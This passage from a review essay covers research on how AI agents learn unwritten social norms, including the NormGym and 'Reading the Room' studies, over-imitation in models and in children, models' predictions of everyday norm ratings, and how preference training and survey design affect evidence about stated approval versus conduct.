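Additional training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy from 53 to 80 percent, but its joint success stayed at zero. Training it both to judge and to act raised joint success to 13.7 percent, or about 7 of 51 test rounds, but it still hardly revised its description of the norm after watching other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

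### A debate behind a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence through conversation. Two established agents and a newcomer discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents follow a hidden norm and share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message also followed it. Otherwise they reply "No response," so the newcomer answers more questions correctly if it learns the norm.

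The 48 norms include using a check mark, starting with the invented word "gramblix", replacing "and" with "drendal", and staying under 30 words. The newcomer watches at first, then takes part more and more often over the 50 questions.

A newcomer that simply had a record of its last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They conclude that models need a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's draft to fit the norm. They built four:

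- **Direct Edit** shows the model past conversations and tells it to make the draft consistent with their communication patterns.
- **Infer + Edit** has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two, then edit the draft to match.
- **Contrastive** also shows the model the newcomer's rejected messages, so that it can look for what they lacked.
- **Theory of Mind** has the model estimate what each established agent believes the norm is, then combine these estimates into one description.

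All four did better than memory alone. Direct Edit did best on average, at about 61 percent. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent when the module used Gemma 4 31B, but only 6 percent with the smaller Qwen3 8B. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was fairly easy, while using a word an exact number of times was hard. Some differences had little to do with the difficulty of the rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B started messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the norm, but when the norm was the equally meaningless "zorbax", it used the word only 2 percent of the time.

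The failure of memory alone doesn't prove that a separate module is necessary. The newcomer was told to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but was never told about a hidden norm. In NormGym, models were prompted to describe the norm at every step, and the best ones succeeded about half the time. Models may often fail to suspect that a rule exists, which is a different problem from failing to work out what it is. A person starting a new job usually expects unwritten rules without being told to.

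### Copying habits along with the rule

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one agent also habitually added stars. The researchers measured over-imitation, the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of these habits.

Modules that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which compare the established agents' messages with the newcomer's, did somewhat better but still copied too many habits. In one run, the Theory of Mind module correctly listed the lightning bolt as required, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It made up purposes for these extra items, such as using stars to mark secondary points.

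A newcomer that copies everything gets its answers but may never learn which feature mattered. To learn this, it would have to leave something out and risk a refusal. If one of four features is the norm, two messages are enough. The first uses two of the features, and the reply shows which pair contains the norm. The second uses just one feature from that pair to show which of the two it is. None of the modules had a step for running such a test. *Reading the Room* recommends that future systems evaluate whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a particular behavior.

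When copying has no downside, it makes sense to skip the experiment and copy everything. The researchers therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied these might run out of space before answering the question. Nearly every combination of module and model then did worse at both answering questions and following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, both measures fell by more than half.

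The researchers infer that the models kept copying, because performance fell most where over-imitation had been highest. That is plausible, but the long habits also changed the examples the modules learned from. A check mark is harder to notice in a message that opens with 14 lines of verse, so even a module that copied nothing could follow the norm somewhat less often.

Some of the copying also came from the instructions. Direct Edit's prompt included an instruction to match the patterns in past conversations, which include habits. Contrastive's editing prompt specified plain text without special characters, although about a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. Its failures on those norms may therefore be little evidence of whether the model had understood them.

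### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested habits, but on a much smaller scale. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a new habit that never drew a sanction. Depending on the norm, the agents either all left by the same door or paused after every move. The pause was easy to mistake for a norm because it is one of the 50 norms in other runs.

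GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the norm and kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a certain door. In one of them, the habit misled it into taking the agents' pauses as evidence of rules about lining up and giving way, and it missed the rule about the door.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the results:

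| | Li and colleagues | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that had to find the norm** | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| **Sanction** | A red X right after the offending move | "No response." to an entire message |
| **Norms** | Eight that the model had already mastered | Norms that the models often failed to follow |
| **Habits** | One, shared by all the other agents | Several, belonging to individual agents |
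| **Sign of confusion** | A false rule or a lower success rate | A habit that appears in the newcomer's message |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the ones in the debate modules, and a red X on a single move gives far more information about what went wrong than a refusal to answer a whole message. Choosing norms that the model had already mastered also made success more likely. A habit might have confused the model more often on the other 42.

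The last difference matters most. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still finish its task within the 100 steps allowed, and Li and colleagues would have counted that as a success. When the habit was to leave by a certain door, the newcomer's task usually specified which exit to use, so copying the habit would have meant failing. Their test therefore shows what GPT-5.6 Sol concluded about the norm, but not whether it would have copied a harmless habit.

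In both studies, models often wrote down rules that nobody enforced, and clearer evidence about sanctions seemed to help, so the findings agree more than they first seem to. A strong model can apparently ignore a habit when the norm is easy for it and every breach gets an immediate, visible penalty. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate would show how much of the difference in results comes from the model and how much from the test.

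### Children also copy needless actions

The term over-imitation comes from research on children. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten in which an adult took a treat out of a puzzle box, using some actions that helped and some that didn't. When the box was transparent, making it clear which actions were pointless, chimpanzees skipped them but three- and four-year-old children still copied them.

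One explanation is that children think the pointless actions are a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that when a puppet later leaves them out, children often criticize it for making a mistake. But *Rethinking Norm Psychology* points out that in such studies children may see the action only once, from one person, which is poor evidence of a norm. Perhaps they protest because something unfamiliar happened, and they have learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what others do.

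*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that this copying increases into adulthood. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* found that 62 percent of children over-imitated at least once, and that those who copied a needless action rated it as more irrational than the other children did. Copying an action therefore doesn't show that someone thinks it is useful or required, and the same caution applies when a model adds a star to its message.

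*Reading the Room* argues that children differ from the models because they copy selectively. It cites a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer needless actions when copying had a material cost. The debate models apparently kept copying even when it used up their words. After reviewing 54 studies, Hoehl and colleagues likewise conclude that over-imitation depends on the task and the situation, and that it usually benefits people.

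Nobody has given children and models the same task, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hoehl and colleagues warn that experiments may exaggerate how much children copy, since they may think the experimenter wants them to repeat everything. Direct Edit included an explicit instruction to do something similar.

### What the tests leave out

Both studies used small artificial communities with one fixed norm and perfectly consistent enforcement. Real groups have many norms, and their members disagree, change their minds and sometimes punish people who have done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. A model that does well in NormGym might still do poorly on a forum where moderators miss most violations.

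The specific scores may also soon be out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these studies, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of the newer models' normative competence.

A perfect score on NormGym's made-up rules would show that a model can learn a norm, but not that it has good judgment about which norms to follow or object to. Some of the allocation norms assign agents to doors or seats by shirt color, and a newcomer succeeds by going where its group belongs, even though such a rule could be segregation among people.

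Neither study tests a norm that most members break. NormGym defines a norm by its sanctions, so a model with perfect normative competence by that definition would learn that drivers may go 35 on the 30 mph road, because the extra 5 mph usually goes unpunished.

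## Is stated approval a better guide than conduct?

An agent that sees drivers pass a 30 mph sign at 35 without getting a ticket still doesn't know what they think of speeding. Its engineers could ask them, but whether the answers would be better evidence than the driving depends on how honestly drivers respond and on whether they base their opinions on how others drive.

### Predicting what people approve of

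Evidence of approval used to require asking people for every judgment, but language models may have made it easier to get. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, flirting and spitting, with 15 situations, such as a bus ride or a job interview, to create 555 scenarios. In a survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings.

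GPT-4.5's answers differed from the average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer to the average than at least 96 percent of participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers.

The comparison put the participants at a disadvantage because they gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Someone who knows exactly what most Americans think of bringing a dog to church, but disagrees with them, counts as inaccurate. A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, asked 320 people to estimate the averages too, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

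Different models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. Because the models' errors are similar, averaging several models helps little. Individual people make much worse estimates than the models, but their errors differ, so averaging their estimates helps a great deal. The follow-up study got its best results by combining people with models.

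The models are also much less reliable about other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' ratings with those of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, although they did much better on kissing and flirting. None reflected the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when asked in Arabic. Engineers could probably use a model's ratings for a robot in Ohio but not for one in Algiers.

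Cheap ratings are not necessarily good ones. A model that predicts people's ratings perfectly will also reproduce their prejudices and their insincere answers.

### How training on approval affects predictions of conduct

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly through preference training. If people nearly always did what they approved of, this further training should not make the model much worse at predicting what they do.

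Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and an "aligned" version from the same developer. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. Before each decision, they gave both models the rules and the history of the game and recorded how much probability each model assigned to the player's options, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The winner of each comparison was the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did. After excluding pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions, they had 235 comparisons, of which base models won 213. They then repeated the test on games with a single round and on choices between lotteries:

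| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Which models win seems to depend on whether the players have a history. In the first round of bargaining, the aligned models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round onward the base models won by 82 to 4. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and repay favors. Shapira and colleagues think aligned models expect less of this behavior because the raters whose preferences guide their training would not endorse some of it. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones.

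They also describe what a common form of preference training would ideally produce:

aligned P(action) ∝ base P(action) × exp(r / β)

Here r is the score an action gets for matching people's preferences, and β controls how close the aligned model must stay to the base model. The formula is approval weighting with an exponential weight. Suppose a base model has learned that 70 percent of drivers on the example road go 35 mph, and that r is 0.2 for 35 mph and 0.9 for 30 mph. The aligned model would give 35 mph a probability of 54 percent with β at 1, but only 0.2 percent with β at 0.1. At the lower setting, the model would be almost useless for predicting traffic.

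However, "normative" has a broad meaning in this study. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. That is a standard of rational self-interest. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few people would call the moral choice. One-shot games are also common in textbooks, so the aligned models may have been giving textbook answers. The study is good evidence that further training makes models worse at predicting long interactions, but only indirect evidence about moral approval.

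In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Further training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every domain, and the loss grew with each new generation of the Qwen models. But the average losses were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations. They also appeared after training in vision and step-by-step reasoning, which have less to do with approval. Further training can also improve predictions, depending on what developers train the model to do. Centaur, which researchers trained further on people's choices in experiments, became better at predicting choices in new ones.

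A model can also describe what people do without acting the same way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, can state how often people give each answer but fail to reproduce those frequencies when they answer one question at a time. An agent could therefore do what people say they approve of and still tell its engineers accurately how people behave.

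### Answers that drift toward the ideal

Some of the pull toward approval seems to come from models' training text. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answers mix what is typical with what is ideal. They asked GPT-4 separately how many hours of television a person watches on average, how many would be ideal, and simply how many a person watches. They did this for 500 quantities in total and could analyze 444. The answer to the third question fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them, compared with about 222 expected by chance.

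Base models leaned toward the ideal too. Llama 3 70B did so for 73 percent of the quantities before further training and 78 percent after it. In another test, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 a list of how many hours people spent on it. When the prompt presented fewer hours as better, GPT-4 correctly reported an average of 45 hours, but the samples it gave averaged 36.5.

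The newer version of the paper asks a plain question, and its results are more convincing than those of the 2024 version, *Exploring Value Biases*. *Exploring Value Biases* asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind. GPT-4 put the calories a person eats in a day at 3.7 and gave similarly small numbers for most other quantities, which counted as a drift toward the ideal whenever the ideal was low.

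Even in the newer version, the model's ideals differed from people's. The strength of GPT-4's drift toward the ideal across topics had almost no correlation with the strength of people's drift (−0.02). The drift can also do harm when the agent needs facts. When GPT-4 played a doctor estimating how long patients would take to recover, 26 of its 35 estimates leaned toward the ideal, which was usually shorter than the average. A hospital that relied on such estimates might send patients home too early.

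### People infer approval from conduct

Stated approval is a limited check on conduct because people often confuse what is common with what is right. In experiments reported in *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017), people's idea of a "normal" amount was a blend of the typical and the ideal. They thought that people watch about 4 hours of television a day, considered 2.5 ideal, and put the normal amount in between. Engineers who ask raters whether 35 mph is "normal" for a road would therefore get an answer that reflects both how fast people drive and how fast raters think they should. The average speed on the example road is 33.5 mph, so raters who consider 30 ideal might call 32 normal, even though nobody in the record drove at that speed.

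People also treat common behavior as moral. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which how common a behavior was consistently influenced how moral people judged it to be. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people infer what is right from what is common and what is common from what is right, and confuse the two when remembering what they have read. In experiments by Goldring and Heiphetz (2020), how common a behavior was in people's own group influenced their moral judgments much more than how common it was in other groups.

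*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar result from a survey in 31 countries. People who thought behaviors such as cheating on taxes were frequent tended to consider them more justified. The survey is weaker evidence, because someone who cheats may both excuse cheating and assume that everyone else does it.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, looked more closely at which opinions change. In six studies with 2,671 people, participants read about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch and wearing socks with sandals. In all but the pilot study, they first rated each act and answered trivia questions. They then reread the story, this time told that either 20 or 80 percent of the people in it were doing the same thing, and rated the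 act again.

The changes in their ratings, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| Question | After learning that the act was common | After learning that it was uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you think it is? | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |

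Learning that an act was common greatly changed what participants thought others approved of, but hardly changed their own moral judgment. This supports using approval ratings, provided that engineers ask people for their own opinion. The large change in perceived approval (first row) isn't necessarily a mistake. People usually do what they approve of, so if 80 percent of a group does something, it makes sense to raise one's estimate of how many approve.

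After learning that an act was common, participants' own judgments of it became slightly more favorable if the act was unfair or unconventional, but not if it was harmful. Drivers' own opinion of speeding may therefore depend more on how many others speed if they think of the speed limit as a convention than if they think of speeding as dangerous.

There are reasons not to rely too much on the near-zero result. Participants had just given their own opinion and may have wanted to appear consistent. They also already had opinions about these acts, and a sentence about strangers in a story is a weak influence compared with years of watching nearly everyone speed. The experiments by Lindström and colleagues suggest that commonness can affect moral judgments more than the near-zero result indicates.

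### Misjudged opinions and flattering answers

A whole group can be wrong about what its members approve of. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view but believe that most others hold it. They then behave as if they held it too, which misleads everyone else. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of the young married men they studied in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

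The same could happen on the 30 mph road. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers privately think 35 mph is too fast there, but each sees most of the others doing 35 and assumes they approve. If an engineer asks whether most people approve of driving at 35, nearly everyone will say yes. If the engineer asks each driver whether they themselves approve, 80 will say no, as long as they answer honestly.

Some people may not mean what they say, since people like to appear fair and responsible to whoever is asking, and saying the right thing is easy. Employers in Milwaukee, for example, claimed to be far more willing to hire people with drug convictions than their callbacks suggested. Some drivers who condemn speeding in a survey may likewise be giving the answer they think they ought to give. Such an answer is still of some use to an agent because it shows what people think they are supposed to approve of,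 but it doesn't show what they would accept from the agent.

Sincere answers can also set a standard that nobody could meet. Suppose raters consider patients one at a time and say that each should get 30 minutes with the doctor. Each rating is reasonable on its own, but if the clinic has one doctor and 40 patients a day, following them all would take 20 hours a day. A record of the doctor's day would show how to set priorities, perhaps by giving most patients 10 minutes and a few an hour.

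A standard that is impossible for people may be easy for a machine. Hardly anyone answers every email on the day it arrives, but a software assistant can, so it has no reason to copy people's delays. It causes problems, though, if it applies the same standard to people, for example by reporting every employee who takes two days to reply.

### Better ways to ask

Survey researchers can get more honest answers by making the survey anonymous. If people don't trust that promise, researchers can add a coin toss. Each driver tosses a coin in private, says "yes, 35 mph is fine" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular driver said yes because of the coin. But if 70 of 100 drivers say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 20 came from the roughly 50 drivers who answered truthfully, so about 40 percent of drivers approve.

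This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 drivers, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 if everyone answered directly and honestly. Engineers would need more than three times as many drivers to match that precision.

Another option is the method that Krupka and Weber (2013) introduced in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, in which participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one in their group. This gives them a reason to predict what others will say rather than give flattering answers. But the method rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong about what everyone else thinks. In the example with 80 silent critics of speeding, a driver would earn the money by saying that 35 mph is fine.

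It also relies on people's beliefs about others, which changed the most in the experiments by Deutchman and colleagues. Averaging many such beliefs works well when people make different mistakes, as they did when they estimated the ratings of everyday behavior, but it can't correct a mistake the whole group shares.

Engineers should ask people privately for their own opinions and pay them for accurate guesses about everyone else's. If the two sets of answers agree, the engineers can be more confident in both. If people privately object to something they believe others accept, the group probably has a norm that few of its members want. An agent that followed the private opinions might surprise people at first, because they would still expect the old behavior.

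To avoid impossible standards, engineers could ask people what they would criticize instead of what would be ideal, or have them compare two complete schedules for the clinic. They could also ask the same people the same question a few weeks later, since an opinion that changes for no reason is a poor basis for a norm. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes stability over time as a relatively neglected issue.

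None of this helps if people sincerely approve of something unjust. An employer who thinks men should have priority for jobs will say so in private too.

### When one source corrects the other

Conduct is better evidence than stated approval when acting on a norm requires a sacrifice that endorsing it doesn't. An employer can easily claim to treat applicants equally, but has to give up some time and perhaps a preferred candidate to call them back equally. Engineers who want to know whether a company follows its own hiring principles should therefore count callbacks. The company's statements remain useful as a standard for judging those callbacks.

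Observing conduct can also correct a rating of a badly described act, because a recording of the event keeps details that a short phrase leaves out. A model that rates "reading in church" as inappropriate would learn more from watching a Sunday service, where most of the congregation reads from hymn books. Observation could also correct the rating of mumbling at the movies, which the models rated lower than people did. According to Strimling and colleagues, mumbling sounds bad as a description but is the most considerate way to talk during a film.

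Stated approval is better evidence than conduct when people have an obvious motive to do what they condemn. A driver who admits to speeding in an anonymous survey and calls it unacceptable isn't trying to look good, and saving time is enough to explain the speeding. The visitors who dropped handbills in the littered parking garage also had a motive, since there was no trash can and the floor was already dirty. An agent that asked them about littering would probably learn more about the norm than one that watched them.

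Stated approval is also better evidence than conduct when people copy one another, because the imitators' behavior adds little information to that of the first few people. The Saudi study is the clearest example. An agent that watched Saudi households would have seen few wives going out to work, and might have wrongly concluded that their husbands objected. If it had asked the men what other men thought, many of their answers would have supported the same conclusion. To learn the men's own views, it would have had to ask each of them privately what he himself thought.
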